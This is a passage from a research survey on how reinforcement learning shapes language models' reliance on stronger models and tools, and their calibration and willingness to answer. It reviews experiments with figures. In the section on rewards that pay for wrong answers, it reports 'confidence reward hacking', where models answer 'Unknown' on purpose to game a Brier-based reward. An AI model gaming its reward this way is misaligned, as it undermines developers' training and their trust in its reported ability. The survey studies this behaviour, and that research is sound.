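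Giving a smaller reward for answers produced with help prevented the collapse, but in one such run, which used a variant of GRPO called Dr. GRPO, the small model still settled at asking for help on 59.8% of problems. When limited to asking on 30% of problems, the Qwen version scored 61.5%, which is worse than training it alone and handing over problems at random. The Llama version scored 66.8%, slightly better than with random handovers, so this evidence that the models asked for help too often is mixed.

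The researchers' own algorithm limits how many problems that only DeepSeek-R1 can solve enter each update. When they raised this limit from 20% to 50% for Qwen, the rate at which it called DeepSeek-R1 rose from 21.3% to 53.7%. The share of all problems that Qwen answered correctly by itself fell from 55.1% to 41.3%, so out of every 100 problems, the second policy handed over roughly 14 that the first would have solved. But total accuracy rose from 74.3% to 90.7%, because DeepSeek-R1 got nearly everything right. Qwen's accuracy on the problems it kept also rose, from 68.9% to 90.1%.

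These more balanced policies also usually worked on a problem before asking for help. In one analysis of 1,607 requests for help, Qwen wrote an average of 185 words of working before asking, and only six requests came within the first 30 words.

### Dependence on tools

Experiments with tools are more common than experiments with a stronger model, and they show how training with constant help can affect later work without it. In a student course project, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, learned to play Countdown, a game of combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model had a calculator to evaluate expressions, but it still had to find the right expression itself.

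The students first trained the model on worked examples from a larger model that used the calculator often. They then ran 100 steps of RL under three conditions: no calculator, constant access, and access that decreased steadily to zero at step 67. The algorithm compared each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts at the same problem. A right answer earned 1 and a well-formed wrong answer earned 0.1, with no penalty for using the calculator. The table shows the share of correct attempts on 50 held-out problems.

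| Calculator during RL | Tested without it | Tested with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.368 | 0.484 |
| Constant | 0.036 | 0.543 |
| Gradually withdrawn | 0.368 | 0.488 |

The model trained with constant access to a calculator scored best with it and by far the worst without it. Withdrawing the calculator gradually during training removed that loss. The average reward kept rising after the calculator was gone, from 0.420 to 0.485, so the model was still improving at unaided work.

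Much of the collapse came from the model's failure to continue when the calculator was gone. The model trained with constant access still tried to call it in about two thirds of its attempts. In one, it needed to make 17 from 49, 41 and 73. It sent 73 − 49 − 41 to the calculator, then sent the number 17 about 130 times and never gave an answer. The expression equals −17, so the model made an arithmetic error as well as failing to proceed, though the students took the attempt as a correct solution that the model never submitted. Even with eight attempts per problem, its chance of at least one success was 0.212, against 0.602 for the model trained without the calculator. The project shows that the model could no longer work unaided, but it does not cleanly separate lost skill from a habit of waiting for the tool.

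The damage also depended on the model's habits before RL. The students repeated the experiment after a different set of worked examples, which left the model calling the calculator less than once in every four attempts. Constant access during RL then did no harm. The model scored 0.579 without the calculator after training with constant access, compared with 0.551 after training without it. This fits the argument that RL strengthens whatever the policy already does often. Each condition was run only once, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

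Larger models also learn to call tools more often when the reward counts only correct answers. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) tracked tool use in Qwen2.5 models of three sizes during RLVR training on mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem, with 16 allowed. The trained models made more calls than the estimated maximum needed for a correct solution, and the smallest model's use rose fastest. This is evidence that some calls were unnecessary, but not that they lowered accuracy.

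*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes the training of a company's in-house model, does report a lower score. GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward taught the model to call a tool whenever it was in doubt, because the mix of training examples made calling the safe choice. A 32-billion-parameter version scored 78.3 on a test of recognising when no available tool fits the request. Adding training examples in which calling was wrong raised the score to 88.5. The model had become too willing to call tools but showed no sign of lost skill.

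Training can also make a model defer too little. In a comparison in *CARE-PO* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model trained with OTC-PO, which discourages tool calls, stopped making them, and its success rate in training fell.

### Teachers that hold a model back

A stronger model can also limit a weaker one by supplying answers for it to learn from. In *HuatuoGPT-3*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 20,000 medical questions with a form of GRPO in which one of the eight responses to each question could come from a teacher, GPT-5 Chat. They kept the teacher's response only if it earned more reward than all of the model's own.

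The model scored 65.4 on HealthBench, which grades medical answers using doctors' criteria. When the researchers kept every teacher response throughout training, it scored only 52.7, close to the teacher's 51.9 and below the 59.8 it reached through RL without a teacher. Chen and colleagues call this teacher-distribution anchoring, in which old teacher responses keep pulling the model towards the teacher after the model has found better ones.

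Results from intermediate rules fit this account. Keeping only expert responses that beat the model's own best attempt worked better than keeping those that beat its average attempt, and keeping those that beat only its worst attempt worked less well still. *Controllable Exploration in Hybrid-Policy RLVR for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) gives a general reason. Because the probabilities of all responses sum to one, raising the probability of an expert's response lowers the total probability of the alternatives, and the model explores less.

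Two details complicate the explanation. First, the researchers' method strengthens learning from teacher words to which the model assigns low probability, so keeping every response may do more harm than it would in ordinary training. A pilot study with standard updates also levelled off early, which suggests that the effect is real even if 52.7 overstates it. Second, keeping every response also hurt where the model had not surpassed its teacher. On the medical part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, it lowered the score from 81.2 to 72.3, although GPT-5 Chat scores 86.8.

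The model could not ask the teacher for anything during or after training, so the experiment does not measure willingness to act. The model failed to gain skill that it could have gained, but it did not lose skill, since it started at 22.1 on HealthBench.

Research on physical control is a closer analogue of consulting, because the learner can query an expert at every step. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) compares five ways of using such an expert on four simulated tasks, with 50 to 100 training runs per method and task. The experts were conventional controllers, such as a feedback rule that keeps the water in tanks at a set level. The baseline was soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard RL algorithm, trained without an expert. The paper identifies three ways the expert's help can fail.

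One training result resembles lock-in. A method called IBRL estimates the value of the expert's action and of the learner's own, then takes the action with the higher estimate. When that is the expert's, the learner gathers no new evidence about its own action. On the water-tank task, where the expert was already 98% as good as SAC, IBRL's final score was 239.4, compared with 243.1 for SAC. This gap of about 1.5% did not recur on a furnace task with a weaker expert. Two methods that don't choose actions this way also finished below SAC on the water tanks, at 239.0 and 237.2, so the missing evidence may not fully explain IBRL's lower score.

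A learner can also fail because it is allowed to correct the expert's action only by a limited amount. On a task of flying an aircraft in a circle, with a poor expert, this method scored 3,211, while the best method scored 9,651. The limit was part of the design, so the result doesn't show that the learner lost skill or became less willing to depart from the expert's action.

The best method on the aircraft task let the expert act alone at the start of training, then handed control to the learner permanently. With a badly tuned expert, its score fell to −6,590, against −4,745 for a method that kept mixing the expert's and learner's actions. SAC without an expert scored −6,099, so the early guidance gave no benefit. The low score came from poor early data rather than from any reluctance by the learner to act.

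A bad expert can still be useful if the learner is free to depart from its advice. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a simulated frozen lake full of holes and an expert that never reached the far side. A learner that could deviate from the expert's route crossed in 98.5% of episodes. Learners trained with two established methods of learning from an expert crossed in 4% and 28%, and one trained by imitation followed by RL never crossed. A learner trained with ordinary RL and no expert never left the start.

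### A model that worked better alone after training with experts

The best evidence against the worry comes from *EAPO* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025). It trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B using RL with three copies of the larger QwQ-32B as experts to consult, then tested it without them. On each mathematics problem during training, the model could reason by itself, give the experts the whole problem, or split it up and ask them about the parts. It then had to write the final answer itself.

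The reward depended only on that answer. If the answer overlapped with the reference answer, the reward was its F1 score, which measures that overlap. An answer with no overlap earned 0.1 if it was in the correct format and 0 otherwise. In their introduction, Song and colleagues mention a penalty for consulting, but their reward formula doesn't include one.

The researchers also reduced the model's access to help by delivering each expert reply with probability 1/*s* at training step *s*. Every reply arrived at step 1, one in ten at step 10 and one in a hundred at step 100. If the model had asked equally often throughout, more than half of the replies it received in the first 100 steps would have come in the first ten. They gradually cut the number of turns allowed per problem too.

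The model consulted the experts often at first and much less later, while its accuracy held steady. Its responses started out shorter than those of a model trained without experts and ended up longer, which is consistent with the model leaving parts of the reasoning to the experts at first and later doing them itself.

Song and colleagues read the fall in calls as a sign that the model had absorbed the experts' skills. The schedule makes this hard to judge. Let *ρ* be the probability that a reply arrives, and suppose that the model carries on alone if it doesn't. Calling then raises the chance of success by

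*ρa* + (1 − *ρ*)*p* − *p* = *ρ*(*a* − *p*).

This shrinks as *ρ* falls but stays positive as long as help is useful, so blocked replies alone would weaken the incentive to call without reversing it. The limit on turns could reverse it, because a call with no reply wastes a turn. *a* − *p* would also shrink as the model became more skilled. The training setup therefore causes part of the fall in calls, and a curve of call rates cannot show how far the model would have learned to call less without those restrictions.

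The scores are more informative because the model had no access to experts during testing. Each score is an average over 32 attempts per problem.

| Test | Before RL | RL without experts | RL with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 51.73 | 67.16 | 70.03 |
| AIME 2025 | 37.19 | 55.09 | 58.01 |
| AIMO 2025 | 38.68 | 55.22 | 64.17 |
| Average | 42.53 | 59.16 | 64.07 |

After RL with experts available, the model working alone scored 4.9 points higher on average than after RL without them. Most of that gain comes from AIMO 2025. The gains on the two AIME tests were about 3 points each, which is less than one problem out of 30. The result recurred with another model, Qwen3-8B, which averaged 49.98 after RL with experts and 45.44 after RL without them. The RL training problems were all mathematical, but the first model also improved on seven tests outside mathematics, averaging 41.59 before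 training, 47.15 after RL without experts and 49.25 after RL with them.

The timing of the help mattered. When Song and colleagues gave the model a constant 2% chance of receiving each reply, keeping the total amount of help the same as in the main run, the average fell to 59.65, barely above RL without experts. Withdrawing help faster gave 59.76, and more slowly gave 62.82. The quality of the experts also mattered, as using copies of the model itself brought no benefit, with an average of 58.85.

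The EAPO results thus show no loss of skill. They don't show whether the model remained willing to act on its own, because it couldn't ask for help in the final tests and might have done so too often if it could. The paper also doesn't report a run in which the model received a reply to every request until the end of training, the condition that caused the damage in the calculator project.

Neither EAPO nor the collapsed runs of Fang, Han and colleagues used a reward that penalized asking for help, yet their outcomes were opposite. One likely reason is the withdrawal of replies, and another is how much asking helped. In the collapsed runs, DeepSeek-R1's answer replaced the small model's, so asking almost guaranteed success. The model in EAPO had to use the replies itself, and at first it used them poorly. Before training, access to three copies of QwQ-32B raised its average only from 42.53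 to 49.39, although QwQ-32B scored 70.19 alone. With so little to gain from asking, the model had more incentive to improve its own reasoning.

In *AIPO* (2026), a model overtook its helpers, unlike the model in EAPO. Qwen2.5-7B trained with copies of itself that it could call on to check its work, gather relevant knowledge and solve parts of problems. It reached 26.5 on AIME 2024, compared with 9.8 for the untrained copy, and did better than every version trained by RL without helpers. When the helper was the much larger Qwen3-30B, the trained model generally did not catch up with it.

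## Does reinforcement learning make models less confident or more?

Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers usually leaves a model over-confident, often more so than it was before training. We would expect the opposite if training taught capable models to distrust their own judgment. A few researchers have reported under-confident models, but none has shown that a right-or-wrong reward reliably produces them.

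A model's stated confidence can differ from its token probability, which is the probability it assigns to the words of its answer. Willingness to act is a separate measure of how often the model attempts a question instead of declining. A change in one measure does not prove a change in the others, and none of them is enough to determine whether a model will consult a stronger model.

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers with similar confidence, take the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's size. An error of 0.10 means confidence is off by ten percentage points on average. Many also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence is no better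 than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

### Confidence before and after training

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They asked the model to state its confidence only after this training.

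Two teams compared RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, measured the token probability of the final choice in multiple-choice questions. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, used a similar measure on four of their seven tests. On the other three, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". The table gives the calibration error, with accuracy in brackets.

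| Model and test | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.53 (39.7%) | – | 0.37 (63.0%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, six other datasets | 0.40 (53.3%) | – | 0.46 (53.9%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, CommonsenseQA | 0.30 (67.5%) | 0.07 (68.6%) | 0.24 (73.7%) |
| Qwen3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.17 (80.5%) | 0.06 (81.3%) | 0.15 (83.8%) |
| Qwen3-4B, average of seven tests | 0.16 (78.2%) | 0.03 (82.0%) | 0.14 (80.6%) |

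RL lowered the calibration error in four of the five rows, but only because accuracy rose toward a confidence that was already too high. If the model was over-confident throughout on HotpotQA, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, which was 0.93 before training and 1.00 after. Its AUROC after training was 0.50, so it stated close to 100% confidence whether it was right or wrong. The calibration error rose on the six datasets where accuracy hardly changed.

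The SFT and RL results in the table are less comparable than they look. Yaldiz and colleagues' SFT models answered directly, while their RL models reasoned first. Xie and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B, which had already been through RL, so their result shows that SFT can repair an RL-trained model's calibration and that further RL does little to improve it.

Token probability is also a doubtful measure of confidence when a model reasons before answering. Yaldiz and colleagues took questions on which a model was almost certain of its answer and replaced its reasoning with reasoning from another question that ended in a different choice. The model switched to that choice in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The final token evidently copies the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability shows how clearly the reasoning points to an answer but is weak evidence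 of whether the model would judge that reasoning sound.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked confidence during a single GRPO run on mathematics with Qwen3-8B. Average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of the calibration error that counts only over-confident groups rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the model was getting better at mathematics. In describing the run, they use only the term "predicted confidence". This was probably a number the model stated, because their token measure multiplies the probabilities of every token in a response, and for a long solution the product would be far below 0.88.

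### Why confidence rises

A right-or-wrong reward doesn't penalize wrong guesses. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average and declining to answer earns nothing, so the model gets the most reward by always guessing. Damani says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* that the reward gives a model "no incentive to express uncertainty".

The same reward also sharpens token probabilities. Suppose that on questions the model cannot tell apart, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A model that chose A 60% of the time and B 40% would get an average reward of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. One that always chose A would get 0.60. RL therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is still right only 60% of the time. SFT on the same questions would leave that probability near 0.60, because SFT fits the model's probabilities to how often each answer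 appears in the data. Xie and colleagues explain their results this way.

Sharpening can push confidence down as well as up. In the models that Xie and colleagues examined, confidence fell towards 0 on answers that were rarely right and jumped to nearly 1 once accuracy passed a certain level. A model whose confidence is close to 0 on answers that are right 20% of the time is under-confident by almost 20 percentage points. The loss of middle values also makes it harder to control how often a model gets help by setting a confidence threshold. When the researchers let Qwen3-4B look up documents whenever its confidence was below a threshold, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the lookup rate only from 25% to 31%. After SFT, the same change increased it from 2% to 84%.

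Ma and colleagues offer a different explanation, a conflict between gradients. They prove that when a model is over-confident, the update that raises accuracy partly opposes the update that improves calibration. The proof assumes that the model tends to be more confident in right responses than in wrong ones. Under that assumption, making right responses more common raises average confidence, which is already too high.

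This argument is weaker than it looks, because the proof assumes a fixed accuracy for confidence to match. Suppose right responses to a question have an average confidence of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.85. If accuracy rises by ten points, average confidence rises by only one, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrows. The conflict between accuracy and calibration may well explain why it is hard to train for both with one reward. It does not explain why over-confidence grew in Ma and colleagues' run. Sharpening seems a better explanation for that.

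The algorithm can also distort the model's confidence when the reward depends on a stated probability. Standard GRPO divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict the probability that disturbing a given gene would strongly affect a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed outcome. The calibration error was 0.29 with standard GRPO, but 0.04 or less when they removed the division or used either of two other RL algorithms. Accuracy was about the same in every case.

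For example, suppose an event happens 80% of the time, and half of a group's forecasts are 80% and half are 90%. The 90% forecast scores 0.118 more than the 80% forecast when the event happens and 0.693 less when it doesn't. On average it scores 0.044 less, as it should. But all forecasts in a group face the same outcome, so dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the two differences equal in size. The 90% forecast then has the higher average simply because it scores higher four times out of five, so training favours it.

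*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents, proves that the direction of the distortion depends on how much rewards vary under each outcome. The division can sharpen a forecast, flatten it or shift probability between outcomes.

Before RLVR became common, developers relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores each response. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) appended random confidence scores to responses and found that reward models gave higher rewards to responses with higher confidence scores, even when the responses were otherwise identical, and even when they were bad. Models trained with such reward models stated higher confidence than they had after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This training directly rewarded stated confidence, which a program that only checks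 answers does not do.

### Willingness to answer

Right-or-wrong rewards also make models attempt more questions. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that refusals often drop sharply after RLVR, and that models with stronger RL training attempted far more questions in a factual test.

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on a version of HotpotQA with two sources missing from each question. Another model judged whether the model had given up in each response. On the hardest questions, training with a right-or-wrong reward cut the share of responses where the model gave up from 26.6% to 6.0% for Qwen3-4B and from 41.7% to 0.3% for Gemma 4 E2B.

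After training, accuracy on those questions rose from 11.4% to 21.3% for Qwen and from 9.3% to 16.9% for Gemma. The share of wrong attempts, calculated by subtracting right answers and abandoned questions, also rose, from 62% to 73% for Qwen and from 49% to 83% for Gemma. The models had no stronger model to consult, so the experiment shows only that they declined less often when declining earned no reward.

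### Rewards that score confidence

A developer can counter over-confidence by making the reward depend on stated confidence, for example through the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that states a confidence of 0.70 scores 0.09 if right and 0.49 if wrong.

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The reward is 1 point for a right answer minus the Brier score. If the model states confidence *s* and its success rate is *p*, its average reward is

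*p*² − (*p* − *s*)².

A model that is right 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.49 if it states a confidence of 0.70. The average falls to 0.40 if it states either 1.00 or 0.40, so understating its confidence by 0.30 lowers the reward as much as overstating it by 0.30. A model that is right with probability *p* and states *p* gets an average reward of *p*², so being right more often also raises its reward.

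With this reward, the calibration error on HotpotQA fell to 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the right-or-wrong reward, and accuracy was 62.1% compared with 63.0%. On the six other datasets the error was 0.21, about half the level without RL but still large. The reward reduced the error more than the instruction to reason about uncertainty did. Giving that instruction to the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward lowered its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model's error was 0.09 without the instruction.

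Other teams have had less success with RLCR. Ma and colleagues tested it on five mathematics benchmarks and found it about four points less accurate than training that separately rewarded the reasoning and the confidence statement. The separate rewards matched ordinary GRPO's accuracy and reduced the calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that an RLCR-style reward had no visible effect on Qwen3-14B. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 over 437 training steps, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had tuned these runs only lightly.

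Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give a likely reason, a form of lock-in. In three models they tested before RL, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5, so training had little chance to reinforce lower values. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's success rate was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

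The problem shrank when the model was first fine-tuned on responses whose stated confidence covered the whole range. This lowered the calibration error under all five RL methods tested.

Calibration training lowers confidence in some right answers as well as wrong ones. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that after training, most errors moved to low stated confidence and right answers moved away from the top of the scale. This is an improvement if the model had been claiming certainty about everything, so a drop in confidence after such training is not evidence of under-confidence.

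### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

A small change to the RLCR reward can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt. Suppose a developer doubles the weight on the Brier score to improve calibration. A model that states its true success rate *p* then scores 2*p*² − *p* on average, which is negative whenever *p* is below 0.5. At a success rate of 0.30, an honest attempt scores −0.12 on average. Answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 is certain to be wrong but perfectly calibrated, so it scores 0.

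Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and observed it in training. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on HotpotQA with missing sources, after training with different rewards.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right or wrong, minus the Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right or wrong, minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
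| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the weight reduced the number of correct answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if the model was giving up on questions it was unlikely to get right. The effect varied by dataset. On one set of mathematics problems, doubling the weight made almost no difference, while on a harder set, accuracy fell to nearly zero at every level of difficulty.

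A logarithmic score is riskier because its penalties have no limit. If it is added at full weight to a right-or-wrong reward, the model gets more reward on average by giving up whenever its success rate is below about 65%. Tan and colleagues used a weight of about 0.19, which kept an honest attempt worthwhile at every confidence the model could state, and found no hacking.

Training on the doubled penalty would lead a model to decline many questions and report low confidence. This behaviour follows from the reward, though it would look like a loss of confidence. The reward's break-even point is 50%, the same as for a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for consulting.

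### Cases of under-confidence

Tan and colleagues also describe runs in which stated confidence became far too low. When they trained Qwen 2.5 3B on the same version of HotpotQA, its average stated confidence settled near 0.1 for hundreds of steps in some runs, even as accuracy improved. This happened with three rewards, including the plain right-or-wrong one. When they repeated the runs from the same starting model, the problem mostly did not recur.

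They suspect that the model misread the scale. It was supposed to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, but often wrote 10 after explaining that its answer came directly from a source. On a scale from 0 to 10, 10 would mean complete certainty.

The RLCR reward could have reinforced such a mistake. A stated confidence of 0.10 scores higher on average than 1.00 when the success rate is below 0.55, as it was on medium and hard questions. A value closer to the actual success rate would have scored higher still, but a model that rarely states one has little chance to learn it. This cannot explain the run with the right-or-wrong reward, where the stated number did not affect the score. In either case, the written explanations show no loss of confidence, so the runs are weak evidence that RL can make a model doubt itself.

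Tan and colleagues could not easily produce under-confidence on purpose either. One of their rewards penalizes over-confidence much more than under-confidence, but on one set of mathematics problems it left the model well calibrated. On the harder set, it lowered accuracy on the easiest problems from 53% to 33%.

The other reported cases come from a much more capable model. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes four forecasts from an audit in which expert forecasters reviewed 130 of the worst forecasts by an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the agent had to judge whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. It multiplied the 1.1 million votes in the primary by the historical ratio of 1.22 and got 1.34 million. It then called the ratio unstable and put the chance at 25%, but more than two million people voted.

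In two other cases, the agent correctly identified how a diplomatic event would happen, but gave it a probability of only 8% or 10%. The fourth is a confident error in the usual sense, because the agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would fall by at least 8% by the end of the year, and it fell by about 5%.

That leaves three cases, all picked from the agent's worst results, so they can't show how often it makes this mistake. They are also unusual examples of under-confidence, since a forecast of 8% is a confident prediction that the event will not happen. The agent gave too little weight to its own analysis and too much to the assumption that things would stay as they were. This is closer to distrusting one's own judgment than a low confidence score is, and a test that only measured the model's stated confidence would not detect it.

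FutureSearch suggests that RLHF could be the cause, by pressuring the model to avoid over-confidence. This is a conjecture, because the post does not compare the model before and after RLHF. The reward models that Leng and colleagues tested in 2024 instead pushed toward over-confidence.

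## Do models ask for help because they doubt themselves?

Models ask for help more often when they are less confident, but self-doubt accounts for only part of their over-consulting. Many ask even on questions they are confident about, and some ask when any reply would lower their score. So raising a model's confidence, as RL usually does, may not stop it from consulting too much. Over-consulting after RL also doesn't show that the model has lost confidence.

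Most of this evidence comes from You and colleagues and from *Nudgeability*. Both tested finished models without comparing a model before and after RL, so they help explain why models ask for help but can't show whether RL made them ask more.

### Confidence affects the decision

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether low confidence makes a model decline to answer. The researchers gave models 1,000 four-option factual questions, first with no way to decline and then with a fifth option to abstain. They measured confidence mainly by the probability a model assigned to its chosen answer in the first round, rescaled to match accuracy on a separate set of questions. For GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, a ten-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Taking the question's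 difficulty into account as well barely improved predictions of whether the model would abstain.

To test causation, the researchers changed Gemma 3 27B's internal activations, the numbers a network passes from layer to layer. They averaged the activations over 25 questions where the model strongly preferred answering to abstaining, then subtracted the average over 25 where that preference was weak. With its activations unchanged, the model abstained on 28.2% of new questions. Adding the difference at full strength while the model read the questions cut abstention to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%.

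They estimate that shifts in confidence account for about two thirds of that effect, and that changes in how the model turns confidence into a decision account for about a quarter. The first share may be too high, because their measure of the shift includes the probability of the "abstain" option, which is close to the decision itself. They also used that probability to pick the 50 questions, so the difference they added may contain some readiness to abstain as well as confidence.

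In the last test, the fifth option was to ask an all-knowing model for advice, and the researchers told the model being tested to choose it only when its confidence was below a stated level. When that level was about 46% and GPT-4o's measured confidence was 80%, it still asked half the time. Evidently, a model can use its confidence to decide when to ask and still ask too often.

You et al. measured confidence in much the same way and found the same link in all seven models in their main experiment. With no charge for waiting, the models asked for help on 38.3% to 97.9% of the questions in their least confident tenth and 0.0% to 52.0% of those in their most confident tenth. For the same price and expert, when the odds that a model's answer was right were twice as high, its odds of asking were 30% to 61% lower, depending on the model.

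### Asking at a certain loss

The seven models were four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, plus Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 4 E4B and SmolLM3-3B. Each received the same 2,291 four-option questions under 54 combinations of terms. The expert's stated accuracy was 60%, 80% or 95%, the fixed fee for consulting was 0, 0.1 or 0.2 points, and the penalty for waiting for the reply had six values from 0 to 1.5 points.

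A right answer earned 1 point, whether it came from the model or the expert, and a wrong one earned 0. At the highest waiting penalty, consulting the expert therefore scored at most −0.5, even with a right answer and no fee, while answering alone scored at least 0. All seven models still consulted the expert, on between 20.8% and 94.1% of trials.

The table compares the models' behaviour with the expected-score rule, which You and colleagues applied to each model's measured confidence.

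| Test | Expected-score rule | What the seven models did |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting cost rises from 0 to 0.1 | Call rate falls by 10.1 to 15.6 points | From a fall of 0.6 to a rise of 14.4 points |
| Accuracy of a free expert rises from 60% to 95% | Call rate rises by 42.0 to 72.4 points | From a fall of 4.3 to a rise of 5.6 points |
| Waiting cost is 0.8 | Never call | Called on 20.3% to 96.2% of trials |
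| Waiting cost is 1.5 | Never call | Called on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials |

At a waiting penalty of 0.8, consulting the best expert earns 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 points on average, less than the 0.25 a model would get by guessing among four options. So the rule also gives a call rate of zero here, whatever the model's confidence.

Introducing a small cost for asking made four of the models ask more often, by 12.0 to 14.4 percentage points. As the cost rose further, only Gemma 4 E4B asked noticeably less often, dropping from 62.0% at a cost of 0.1 to 56.0% at 1.5. Four models also asked slightly less often when a free expert became more accurate. The models' decisions depended on their own success rate *p* but hardly at all on the expert's accuracy *a*, and the cost *c* often had the opposite effect to the one the expected-score rule prescribes.

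Introducing the small penalty for asking made five models ask for help more often at every level of confidence. Qwen3-32B then asked on 83.9% of the questions it was most confident about, while the rule would have had none of the models ask on more than 4.9% of such questions. The model may have doubted itself in a way that token probabilities miss. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence correlates only weakly with the probability of its answer, and that each separately helps predict abstention. But no kind of self-doubt could justify asking when the penalty was 1.5.

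These figures have two important limits. You et al. switched off the models' reasoning mode and read each decision from the first token of the response, so the models had no chance to work out the scores before choosing. They also used only models that asked for help on 5% to 95% of questions when an 80%-accurate expert was free, which excluded any model that nearly always or nearly never asked.

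A wider survey of 46 models from nine developers partly addresses the second point. It mostly used an expert with 80% accuracy and never included a fixed fee. At the highest waiting cost, 28 models asked for help on clearly more than 5% of questions, and 16 of those asked on clearly more than half. The other 18 showed no clear sign of the problem. The number of questions per price ranged from 100 to 1,000 and the response format varied by model, so the survey is a rough guide to how common the behaviour is.

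The rate also depends on the task. At a waiting cost of 1.5, Gemma 4 E4B asked for help on 56.0% of trials in the main experiment but on only 12.3% of questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Qwen3-4B still asked on 58.3% of the ARC-Challenge questions. The researchers also rotated the option labels in the ARC-Challenge test.

### Why a price can increase asking

The mention of waiting seems to be part of the reason. In one control, You and colleagues made help free and added a statement that the expert would reply after 0 seconds. This didn't change the scores, yet five of the seven models asked more often, by 0.7 to 23.0 points. Extending the wait to ten seconds, with help still free, lowered asking by 8.1 points in Qwen3-32B and by less than two points in two others. Any sentence about the expert may make a model more likely to consult it, though the experiment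 doesn't test this directly.

Difficulty with arithmetic does not explain the increase. When the researchers gave the models the average score for consulting, so they only had to compare it with their own chances, the first charge still made all seven ask more often, by 0.7 to 12.0 points. Gemma 4 E4B's rate of asking rose by 12.0 points even with a reminder to maximise its expected score.

The models were still bad at the arithmetic. In a separate test, the researchers gave each model only its own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the penalty for consulting, then asked whether consulting or answering alone would score higher. With figures of 70%, 90% and 0.3, for instance, consulting earns 0.60 on average and answering alone earns 0.70. The models chose correctly on 58.5% to 69.0% of trials, where always giving the same response would score 50%. They could compare two numbers with at least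 98.5% accuracy. When the researchers supplied both average scores, the models picked the better action on 83.4% to 99.7% of trials.

Self-doubt should play no part in this test, because the prompt states the model's own accuracy. But some models struggled to find that figure, and the least successful reported it correctly only 53.7% of the time when asked. A model allowed to reason first could presumably do the subtraction, so the errors may be specific to decisions made without reasoning.

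Giving models the finished calculation did not reliably help. On ARC-Challenge, showing each of the three models tested a table with its confidence and the average score for consulting lowered the accuracy of its own answers by 5.6 to 35.6 points. Unrelated text of the same length did much less harm. The table's effect on the overall score ranged from a loss of 0.265 points per question to a gain of 0.026.

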